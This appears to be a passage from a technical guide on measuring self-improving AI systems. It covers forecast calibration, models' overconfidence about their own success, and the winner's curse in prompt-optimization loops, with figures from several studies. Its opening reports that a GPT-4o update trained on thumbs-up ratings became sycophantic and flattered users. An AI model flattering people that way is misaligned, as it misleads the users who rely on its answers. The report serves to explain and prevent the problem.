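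Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed it as a risk, so good results on other measures gave little information about it. The user trial was a poor substitute because its metrics included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in the trial too.

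The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI weighed this impression against positive numbers and launched the update. Two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

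Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new evaluations can catch sycophancy if it returns. To catch behaviours that nobody has thought to measure, OpenAI plans to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release.

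## Correcting biased and overconfident forecasts

Simple arithmetic can correct some forecasting errors that follow a pattern. A forecaster may be too optimistic by about the same amount each time, consistently misjudge the size of gains, or state probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Adjusting the numbers would not have fixed OpenAI's misjudgment of the GPT-4o update, which happened because its launch tests did not track sycophancy.

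Forecasting errors differ between settings. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions but overestimated effects in social-science experiments. A developer therefore has to use the system's own log to measure these errors.

### A constant bias

The test for a constant bias is the mean signed error, and the correction is to subtract it from new forecasts. The bias should be clearly larger than its standard error:

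standard error of the bias = standard deviation of the errors / √(number of records)

Suppose a forecaster has overestimated 25 gains by 4 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 7 points. The standard error of that average is 1.4 points, so the bias is probably real, and a forecast of +6 should be lowered to +2.

The average error can also differ between types of change. If the forecaster overestimated the effects of ten prompt edits by 10 points and had no average error on fifteen tool edits, the mean error across all 25 is 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from every forecast would make the forecasts for tool edits too low on average.

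### Gains of the wrong size

Fitting the line from the first section, measured gain = a + b × forecast gain, shows whether forecasts are too large or too small. The fitted line can also be used to correct new forecasts. In the earlier four-change example, a was −1 and b was 0.5, so a new forecast of +10 points would become +4.

Bansal and colleagues fitted the opposite line, which predicts forecasts from actual changes, and took its slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5 as a sign that the model underestimates changes. But a user should scale the model's forecasts down by about a fifth.

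To see why, write f for the forecast and g for the measured gain. The two slopes are

slope of forecasts on gains = cov(f, g) / var(g)

slope of gains on forecasts = cov(f, g) / var(f)

Their product is cov(f, g)² / (var(f) × var(g)), which is the squared correlation, R². Therefore

slope of gains on forecasts = R² / slope of forecasts on gains = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

Bansal and colleagues don't make this calculation, but applying it to their published figures gives 0.72 for both Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3.

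Both slopes are correct, but one describes the average forecast for a given gain, and the other describes the average gain for a given forecast. For changes that gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2σ on average. For changes that it forecasts will gain 2σ, the average gain should be about 1.6σ. The second average is more useful for deciding whether to adopt a change, because only the forecast is known at that point. Both slopes can be below 1 because the correlation is imperfect. The largest gains include some that the forecaster failed to predict, and the largest forecasts include some mistakes.

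Noise in the tests also flattens Bansal and colleagues' slope of forecasts on measured gains, but on average it doesn't change the slope of measured gains on forecasts. As a hypothetical example, if noise made up a fifth of the variance in measured gains, the slope of forecasts on true gains would be 0.76 instead of 0.61. Part of the apparent underestimation may therefore come from noise.

Multiplying a forecast by 0.80 works only if the average forecast and the average gain are both near zero. The general formula is

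expected gain = average gain + 0.80 × (forecast − average forecast)

The average forecast and the average actual change were probably both near zero in this experiment, because half the ideas were attempts to lower the score and the fitted lines had intercepts near zero. They may not be near zero in an ordinary improvement loop. If past changes lost 1 point on average and the average forecast was +2, a forecast of +8 should become −1 + 0.80 × (8 − 2) = +3.8. Multiplying the forecast by 0.80 alone would give +6.4.

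The slope may also differ in an ordinary loop, and estimating it takes a fairly long log. With 20 records, forecasts with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a scatter of 5 points around the line, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.29, so a measured slope of 0.5 could easily come from a true slope near 0 or near 1.

### Probabilities that are too extreme or too timid

A reliability table groups past probability forecasts by size and compares the average forecast in each group with how often the event happened. The numbers in this table are invented.

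| Forecast chance of helping | Changes | Average forecast | Share that helped | Corrected forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 20 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 20–40% | 20 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 20 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 80–100% | 20 | 90% | 75% | 75% |

This forecaster has no overall bias, since it forecast 50% on average and half the changes helped, but its probabilities are too extreme. An underconfident forecaster would show the opposite pattern. For example, of the changes it gave a 25% chance of helping, only 10% would help. The expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and result, weighted by the number of changes in each row, and here it is 10 percentage points, or 0.10.

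A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. One version uses log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

corrected log odds = a + b × stated log odds

A b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a b above 1 pushes them away from it. The constant a raises or lowers all the forecasts. In the table, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so the correction takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The correction lowers the Brier score from about 0.234 to 0.221.

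Fitting two numbers to all 100 records is safer than correcting each row separately, because each row has few records. Even if the true chance of success in the second row were 30%, 8 or more of its 20 changes would help 23% of the time. It's also best to fit the correction on older records and check it on newer ones.

A forecaster who states the base rate every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good change from a bad one. AUROC measures how well forecasts separate the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Platt scaling with a positive b leaves AUROC unchanged.

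### Whether models can predict their own success

Several recent studies measured how well language models predict whether they will succeed at a task. This ability is easier to test than forecasting the effect of an edit, because the test requires only a set of tasks, not a log of changes.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before a coding agent started a task, a second agent built on the same model read the issue and the code and estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models for the same kind of estimate on command-line tasks, based on the task description alone. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry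 that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then worked on them for about three weeks.

| Study | Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% |
| | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% |
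| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Every model was overconfident, predicting more successes than it achieved. The error is mainly a constant bias rather than a problem of extreme probabilities. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' test had Brier scores of 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Always forecasting each model's average success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the forecasts were at best slightly informative about which tasks were harder.

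Khaitan and colleagues' result is the most extreme, partly because the model chose the problems by its own forecasts, which favours problems it had overrated. After 13 unsuitable problems were excluded, the model had solved 9 of the remaining 87, while its forecasts added up to about 54. The forecasts still tended to be higher for the problems it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 3 of the 61 problems to which it gave less than a 70% chance, and 6 of the 26 to which it gave 70% or more.

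Dividing the odds of every forecast by about 16 would bring the expected number of solutions down to nine, the actual number. Forecasts averaging 52.5% would become about 6%, close to the actual rate of 5%, but forecasts averaging 82.5% would become about 23%, well below the actual rate of 38%. So the original probabilities were far too high, but the differences between them may have been too small. The evidence that the differences were too small comes from only nine solutions, some of which used the same argument.

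A bias in success forecasts doesn't always bias the predicted effect of a change. If a model overestimates both the current system and the changed one by 30 points, the errors cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other. But if it forecasts only the changed system and compares that with the current system's measured score, the predicted gain is 30 points too high. Xie and colleagues compare a forecast with a measured score in this way, so their revision rule needs a bias correction.

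### Whether experience reduces overconfidence

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline a contract. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each task and could see its earlier decisions and results.

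Some models became less overconfident, but after nine contracts they all still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Most models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, so the higher profits came mainly from accepting fewer contracts.

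Forecasts made partway through a task weren't reliably better either. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a SWE-bench task, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had separate agents judge the partly finished work. The agents' confidence usually fell, but by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the drop was little help in deciding which attempts to stop.

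Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to review the finished patch. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average overestimate from 39 to 26 points, but it lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), much as subtracting a constant would. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. The 0.01 would be too favourable if they fitted and tested the scaling on the same 100 tasks. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches, which suggests that the reviewers found some real faults, but these differences could be due to chance.

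Training on outcomes can correct much of the bias. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that was trained on simulated household tasks and rewarded at each step according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. The trained agent could predict at its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A forecaster trained this way on a log of changes might learn which tasks are hard without learning what a particular edit will do.

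### Why calibration decays

All these corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones. That assumption becomes less reliable with each edit a system makes to itself.

A correction based on old records may be wrong for a newer version of the agent. For example, if a forecaster always predicts a success rate of 80% and the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the right correction is to subtract 50 points. If the agent then improves to 60%, the same correction still gives a forecast of 30%, which is now 30 points too low. Suvarna and colleagues found a small change in bias between two benchmarks. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overestimates grew by 2 or 3 points.

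The kind of edit proposed also changes over time. Early edits may fix crashes, while later ones adjust prompts that already work, so the forecaster's errors on early edits may be a poor guide to its errors on later ones.

Acting on a forecast can prevent anyone from checking it. If a forecaster predicts that an edit will break a task and the agent revises the edit, nobody finds out whether the original would have broken it. This happened repeatedly in Xie and colleagues' coding runs. Similarly, a system that drops changes forecast to do poorly has no outcomes to record in the rows of its reliability table for low forecasts.

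There are too few recent records of forecasts and outcomes to estimate a forecaster's bias precisely. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 7 points, a bias estimated from five records has a standard error of 7/√5, or about 3 points. Subtracting this estimate improves forecasts on average only if the true bias is larger than about 3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 49 records, and the system may have changed dozens of times by then.

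Xie and colleagues restart their correction whenever a new forecaster takes over. They calculate its starting value from the five changes used to compare the two forecasters, then replace that value with results from the new forecaster's own forecasts. This avoids mixing the errors of different forecasters, but the correction may briefly depend on one or two results.

### Comparing the remedies

Giving more weight to recent records accounts for gradual drift in the bias. The best number of records to use depends on how fast the bias drifts. The table assumes that it drifts steadily by half a point per change and that individual errors have a standard deviation of 7 points.

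| Latest records averaged | Error from noise (points) | Error from drift (points) | Combined error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Averaging seven records works best here, and using all 40 would be about three times worse. A running estimate that moves a quarter of the way towards each new error does equally well. Neither method reduces the error below about 3 points, so when the measured bias is small, it makes sense to subtract only part of it. If biases in similar systems are typically about 3 points in either direction, the best correction after five records is about half the measured bias.

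Giving the recent record more weight can't supply results for changes that were never tested. To get those results, the developer has to test some randomly chosen changes regardless of their forecasts. Suppose a system rejects 60 changes because of their forecasts but tests a random 6 of them anyway. If 2 of the 6 help, the best estimate is that about 20 of the 60 would have helped, though with so few tests the true number could be very different. At the earlier prices, six tests cost about 2,100 dollars on SWE-bench and 30 dollars on Polyglot, so this method suits systems with inexpensive tests. If forecasts lead to revisions instead of rejections, the developer can test some randomly chosen original drafts as well as the revised versions.

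A developer can widen a forecast's interval to account for uncertainty in the correction without running more tests. With errors of 7 points, a 95% interval that ignores this uncertainty extends about 14 points on each side of the forecast. If both the bias and the 7 points are estimates from five records, the interval should extend about 21 points on each side, so a corrected forecast of +4 has an interval from −17 to +25. The wider interval doesn't make the forecast more accurate, but it shows that the forecast is too uncertain to justify adopting the change untested. Even this interval may be too narrow, because it doesn't allow for drift.

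Abstention means not acting on a forecast when the forecaster is unsure. Zheng and colleagues' agent ignores choices with a stated confidence below 0.7. Such a threshold fails if the forecaster is confident about nearly everything, as Gemini 3 Pro was when it forecast an average 99% chance of success. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success. Developers should therefore base the threshold on how accurate the forecaster has been at each confidence level. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time when it states 0.7 and 75% of the time when it states 0.9, a developer who needs 75% accuracy should set the threshold at 0.9.

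Abstaining is also sensible when a change is unlike anything in the log, however confident the forecaster is, because no records exist to check that confidence against. The developer can then use the base rate to decide whether the change is worth testing.

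## Why the chosen change gains less than its test score suggests

Even unbiased test results become misleading when a developer keeps only the best one. Suppose a developer tests four edits that have no effect, and each measured gain has an independent error of 4.2 points, as in the earlier 100-task example. Over many repetitions of this test, each edit's measured gain would average zero, but the highest of the four would average about 4.3 points. A developer who adopts the highest-scoring edit would therefore expect an improvement of about 4 points, although the true gain is zero.

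### The optimizer's curse

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that it affects anyone who uses imperfect estimates to pick the best option. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest of four by 1.03, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

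Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the average error of the top estimate is never negative. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(A) − value(A) ≥ estimate(A) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than B, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than A's. B's estimate is unbiased, so the last difference averages zero, and the first must therefore average zero or more.

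The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often, but it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper gives new figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of the 0.22 reported in 2006, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

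### Selection and forecaster bias

The mean signed error doesn't show this problem. It is zero across the four useless edits, so subtracting it leaves the winner's +4.3 unchanged. In a log of only adopted changes, the average error does include the effect of selection, but mixes it with the forecaster's bias. The log needs to include every tested candidate, as it does for base rates.

Testing the chosen change again on new tasks removes the selection effect, since the new errors had no influence on the choice. This only works if the second estimate is unbiased. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could raise employment above the level of a random one. A standard method, which uses a model's predictions both to choose the assignments and to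 evaluate them, estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that training a separate model for the evaluation doesn't always help, because both models can make the same systematic errors.

A second language model's forecast is probably a poor check on an edit, because the second model may overrate the same kinds of edits as the first model. A test on new tasks measures the edit's actual effect.

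### How much of the winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt this theory to a loop that writes several candidates, scores them on a selection set, and adopts the best one if it beats the incumbent. Their model divides each result into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The candidates' true gains vary with standard deviation s. Their measured gains contain a shared error because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those tasks, all the gains look larger than they are. Each measured gain also contains an individual error, with standard deviation e, which depends on how well the tasks happen to suit that candidate.

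Comparing the winner with the average candidate cancels the shared error, which appears in both. Measured gains then vary around their average with a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). If m is again the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

measured lead = m × √(s² + e²)

Only part of this lead is real. The slope of true gains on measured gains is their covariance divided by the variance of the measured gains. The covariance is s², because the errors are unrelated to the true gains. Therefore

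real lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose four candidates attempt 64 tasks and their true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. If any two candidates get different results on about 10% of the tasks, the individual noise is about 2.8 points. For four candidates m is 1.03, so the measured lead is 1.03 × √(2² + 2.8²), or about 3.5 points. The real fraction is 4/11.84, or 34%, so about 1.2 points of the lead are real and the other 2.3 are luck.

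The chosen change can be better than the average candidate and still be worse than the current system. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the current system, the chosen change will, on average, appear to gain about half a point but actually lose 1.8.

Adopting only candidates with a positive measured gain adds a further bias, even with a single candidate. For example, if an edit truly loses 4 points and the test's total noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the edit will beat the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, it will appear to gain 2.1 points on average, which overstates its effect by 6.1 points.

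### What Hu and Tang measured

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions by the kind of answer required (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the language model received its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four rewrites. In some runs, they also scored every rewrite on 600 tasks that the loop never used.

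The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. Later rewrites improved on the current instruction only 4% to 39% of the time, depending on the model and task, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Rewrites in these loops therefore tended to do worse than the Darwin Gödel Machine's working edits, which had an average effect close to zero.

The researchers checked the formula for the real lead by repeatedly splitting the 600 tasks into a small set for selecting a change and a larger set for measuring true effects. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the formula's prediction of how much of the chosen change's measured lead was real was off by 0.064 on average, as a fraction of that lead. The average error was 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects. With 16 selection tasks, between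 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real.

They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs per setting. Each loop reused one selection set for 20 generations. In the table, the gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the gain is the final held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's held-out accuracy. Both are in points.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 tasks | Gap, 64 tasks | Gap, 256 tasks | Gain, 16 tasks | Gain, 64 tasks | Gain, 256 tasks |
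| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +18.5 | +24.2 |
| Larger model, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +19.8 | +20.4 |
| Small model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Small model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 | +3.1 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. On Banking77, the average measured improvement in the loops with 16 tasks was 12.5 points, although the instructions had become slightly worse. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it had no clear benefit on GSM8K and none on Banking77, where few rewrites helped.

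A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the average gain reported for its loops was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. The experiments covered only instructions, not agents or code. Agents' results vary more between runs, and according to the formula, this extra noise should increase the overstatement if the true spread stays the same.

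### Overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2

Established prompt optimizers also reuse a set of tasks to choose among candidates. GEPA rewrites an instruction after a language model has examined the instruction's failures, and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed group of instructions and then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both and scored the returned programs on the 600 held-out tasks.

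| Optimizer and task | Validation tasks | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | +45.0 | +18.5 | 26.5 |
| | 256 | +17.0 | +19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | +22.5 | +3.7 | 18.8 |
| | 256 | +4.5 | +0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | +11.2 | +5.8 | 5.5 |
| | 256 | +12.1 | +11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | +5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| | 256 | +2.5 | +0.1 | 2.4 |

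The largest overstatements were about 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, both with 16 validation tasks. These overstatements are in the scores that the optimizers use internally. They don't affect the gains published in the paper that introduced GEPA, because it reports accuracy on separate test sets.

GEPA's overstatement was larger partly because it had more candidates to choose from. With the same budget of 2,250 task evaluations, it accumulated 91 programs when the validation set had 16 tasks and 9 when it had 256. The highest of 91 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the highest of 9. GEPA also selects programs to develop further by their scores on the same validation set, which the formula doesn't account for. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the size the formula predicted.

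### Reusing the same selection set

The formulas assume new tasks for every decision, but most loops reuse the same tasks, so the incumbent keeps whatever part of its score came from luck. Suppose an incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scores 68% on the selection set, partly because the loop chose it for doing well on those tasks. A candidate that scores exactly its true accuracy of 64% will lose, although it is 4 points better.

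Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Its strength depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the candidates share. Because the candidates are rewrites of the incumbent, they may do well on the same tasks for the same reasons. If the candidate above inherits half of the incumbent's 8 points of luck, it will score 68% and tie with the incumbent.

The results fit this explanation. With 16 tasks, the incumbent's excess score averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20. When a candidate replaced an already selected incumbent, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 5.2 points on average. This is less than the 9.7 points that the model for new tasks predicts, as one would expect if each candidate had to overcome the incumbent's luck as well as its true accuracy.

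Lock-in may make a loop reject real improvements, but this is unproved. In generations 11 to 20 of the runs that scored every candidate on held-out tasks, only 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% had higher held-out accuracy. But nearly all the apparent missed improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may be noise. The researchers also never varied the incumbent's luck alone, so they can't say that this luck caused the rejections.

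Drawing new tasks for every generation prevents lock-in but may do more harm than good. When most candidates are worse than the incumbent, each generation gives another harmful one a chance to win by luck. In a small test on TREC with 64 tasks and three runs per method, loops with new tasks adopted 33 changes and had an average held-out gain of 14.4 points, while loops that reused their tasks adopted 16 and gained 21.3 points. The loops with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per generation, so the difference may have other causes.

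### Stricter rules for adoption

Greedy acceptance means adopting the best-scoring candidate whenever it beats the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared it with three stricter rules:

- McNemar's test adopts the winner only if it has significantly more fixes than breaks. This is a one-sided version of the binomial test described earlier.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the winner on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
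- The Bayes gate adopts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive, given its score and the effects of rewrites in earlier pilot runs. Its measured gain must also be positive.

None of the alternative acceptance rules beat greedy acceptance over complete runs. With 16 tasks, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below it on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. McNemar's test ended 7.4 points below on TREC with the small model and 12.3 below with the larger one. With that few tasks, a candidate must fix at least five and break none to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level, which is a measured gain of 31 points. Most of the useful early rewrites gained less than that.

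The same rules did help in tests of single decisions on new tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by about half a point. The Bayes gate did 0.77 points better per decision, mostly because it adopted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. In a complete run, the incumbent's lucky score may already block many of the same candidates. A stricter rule would then help less, and it could still reject a good early rewrite. This explanation depends on lock-in, and neither has been proved.

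### Shrinking the winner's score

The easiest remedy is to reduce the estimate, which takes no extra tests. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how much such options are usually worth. The slope correction for forecasts is a version of this method.

For a group of K candidates, the expected true gain of the winner in Hu and Tang's model is

expected gain = μ + A × (winner − group average) + B × (group average − μ)

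Here μ is the average true gain of comparable past candidates, "winner" is the winner's measured gain, and

A = s² / (s² + e²)

B = s² / (s² + e² + K × c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the shared error. B is smaller than A because the shared error moves the whole group together, so a high group average may only mean that the incumbent had bad luck.

Suppose the four candidates in the example have net results of +3, −1, −2 and −4 tasks out of 64. The winner's measured gain is 4.7 points and the group average is −1.6. If the shared error is also 2.8 points, A is 0.34 and B is 0.09. With a past average of −3, the winner's expected gain is −3 + 0.34 × 6.25 + 0.09 × 1.4, or about −0.8 points. If the past average were zero, the expected gain would be about +2 points. So the same test result could justify adopting or rejecting the change, depending on the past average.

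A developer can estimate s and e from a loop's logs if the loop saves the result of every task. For each pair of candidates, the developer calculates the variance of the difference between their task results, halves it, and divides by the number of tasks. The average over pairs is e². Subtracting e² from the variance of the measured gains within a group leaves s². Hu and Tang found that, with 16 tasks, winners' leads shrunk using these estimates were within 0.6 points of the held-out leads on average, while unshrunk leads were off by 5.0 points. The estimate from a single run was much less precise.

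Shrinkage doesn't change which candidate wins if every candidate's lead shrinks by the same fraction. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of online experiments, treats choosing an option and estimating its value as separate problems. Suppose the chosen option measured 68 and is truly worth 64, while the best option is truly worth 66. The measured score is 4 points above the chosen option's true value and 2 points above the best option's, and choosing the wrong option loses 2 points. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected scores worked best for choosing an option. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. It uses one part of the data to choose and another to evaluate, then swaps the parts.

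### Enlarging the selection set

A larger selection set reduces the overstatement and improves the choice. The table applies the formula to four candidates with a true spread of 2 points and the same rate of disagreement between them as before.

| Selection tasks | Individual noise (points) | Measured lead | Real lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
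| No limit | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Adding tasks raises the real lead slowly because noise falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. At the earlier SWE-bench price, testing four candidates on 256 tasks instead of 64 would cost about 4,500 dollars more and add half a point to the real lead.

Testing more candidates on fewer tasks each can work equally well for the same budget. By the same formula, 16 candidates on 16 tasks each and four candidates on 64 tasks each both take 256 evaluations and give a real lead of about 1.2 points. But the measured lead is 10.5 points with 16 candidates and 3.5 with four. GEPA's results are similar. With a fixed budget, a larger validation set did not increase its held-out gains, but it sharply reduced the overstatement. MIPROv2, however, chose from largely the same instructions with either validation set, and the larger set raised its held-out gain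 on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points across all five pairs of runs combined.

### Scoring the start and the end on fresh tasks

Neither shrinkage nor a larger selection set fully removes the luck that the current version accumulates on reused tasks. A developer can measure this luck by scoring the starting and current versions on tasks not used in the loop. Hu and Tang compared this audit with the alternatives in 151 runs with 16 selection tasks.

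| Estimate of the total gain | Extra evaluations | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 fresh tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 fresh tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 fresh tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage looks unbiased in this table because its errors in different settings cancel. Under greedy acceptance, its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings. It lowered the estimated gain too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks.

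An audit on 64 tasks used a tenth as many evaluations as the loop, but its typical error of 5.7 points was nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. An audit of that size can reveal that a gain of 15 points is false, but it can't confirm a real gain of 3. Measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred tasks. The audit tasks also can't be used to make later decisions. If the developer runs several loops and keeps the one with the best audit score, that score will be too high because the audit tasks were used for selection.

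### Reporting a result after a long search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate procedure called SIREN for reporting a score after a search. It starts when the search is over and the developer has a fixed shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of tasks:

1. The program randomly divides the pool into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
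2. It scores every candidate on the scoring half and gives higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. It calculates the weighted average of their scores on the evaluation half.
4. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.
5. It calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the tasks, which shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the pool.

Each split uses different tasks to set the weights and to evaluate the result, but every task can be used for both purposes across different splits. The interval also accounts for uncertainty about which candidates should get more weight, and calculating it doesn't require rerunning the search.

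The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models and two search methods. The winner's score on the full pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. On mathematics with random search, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

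This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule, which hardly distinguishes between candidates. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which lies between 0 and 1. If two candidates score 40% and 30%, the better one gets only 52.5% of the weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average performance, and some of the winner's apparent excess may be a real advantage over that average. The researchers acknowledge that differences between selection rules account for part of the gap.

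With gradual weights, small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the result, which the mathematics behind the confidence intervals requires. When candidates were nearly tied in simulations, 95% intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for gradual weights. The intervals treat the search and its shortlist as fixed, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone ran the search again. A developer who will adopt only the top scorer can get a more direct answer by choosing it first and then testing it on fresh tasks.

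## How much testing to require before adopting a change

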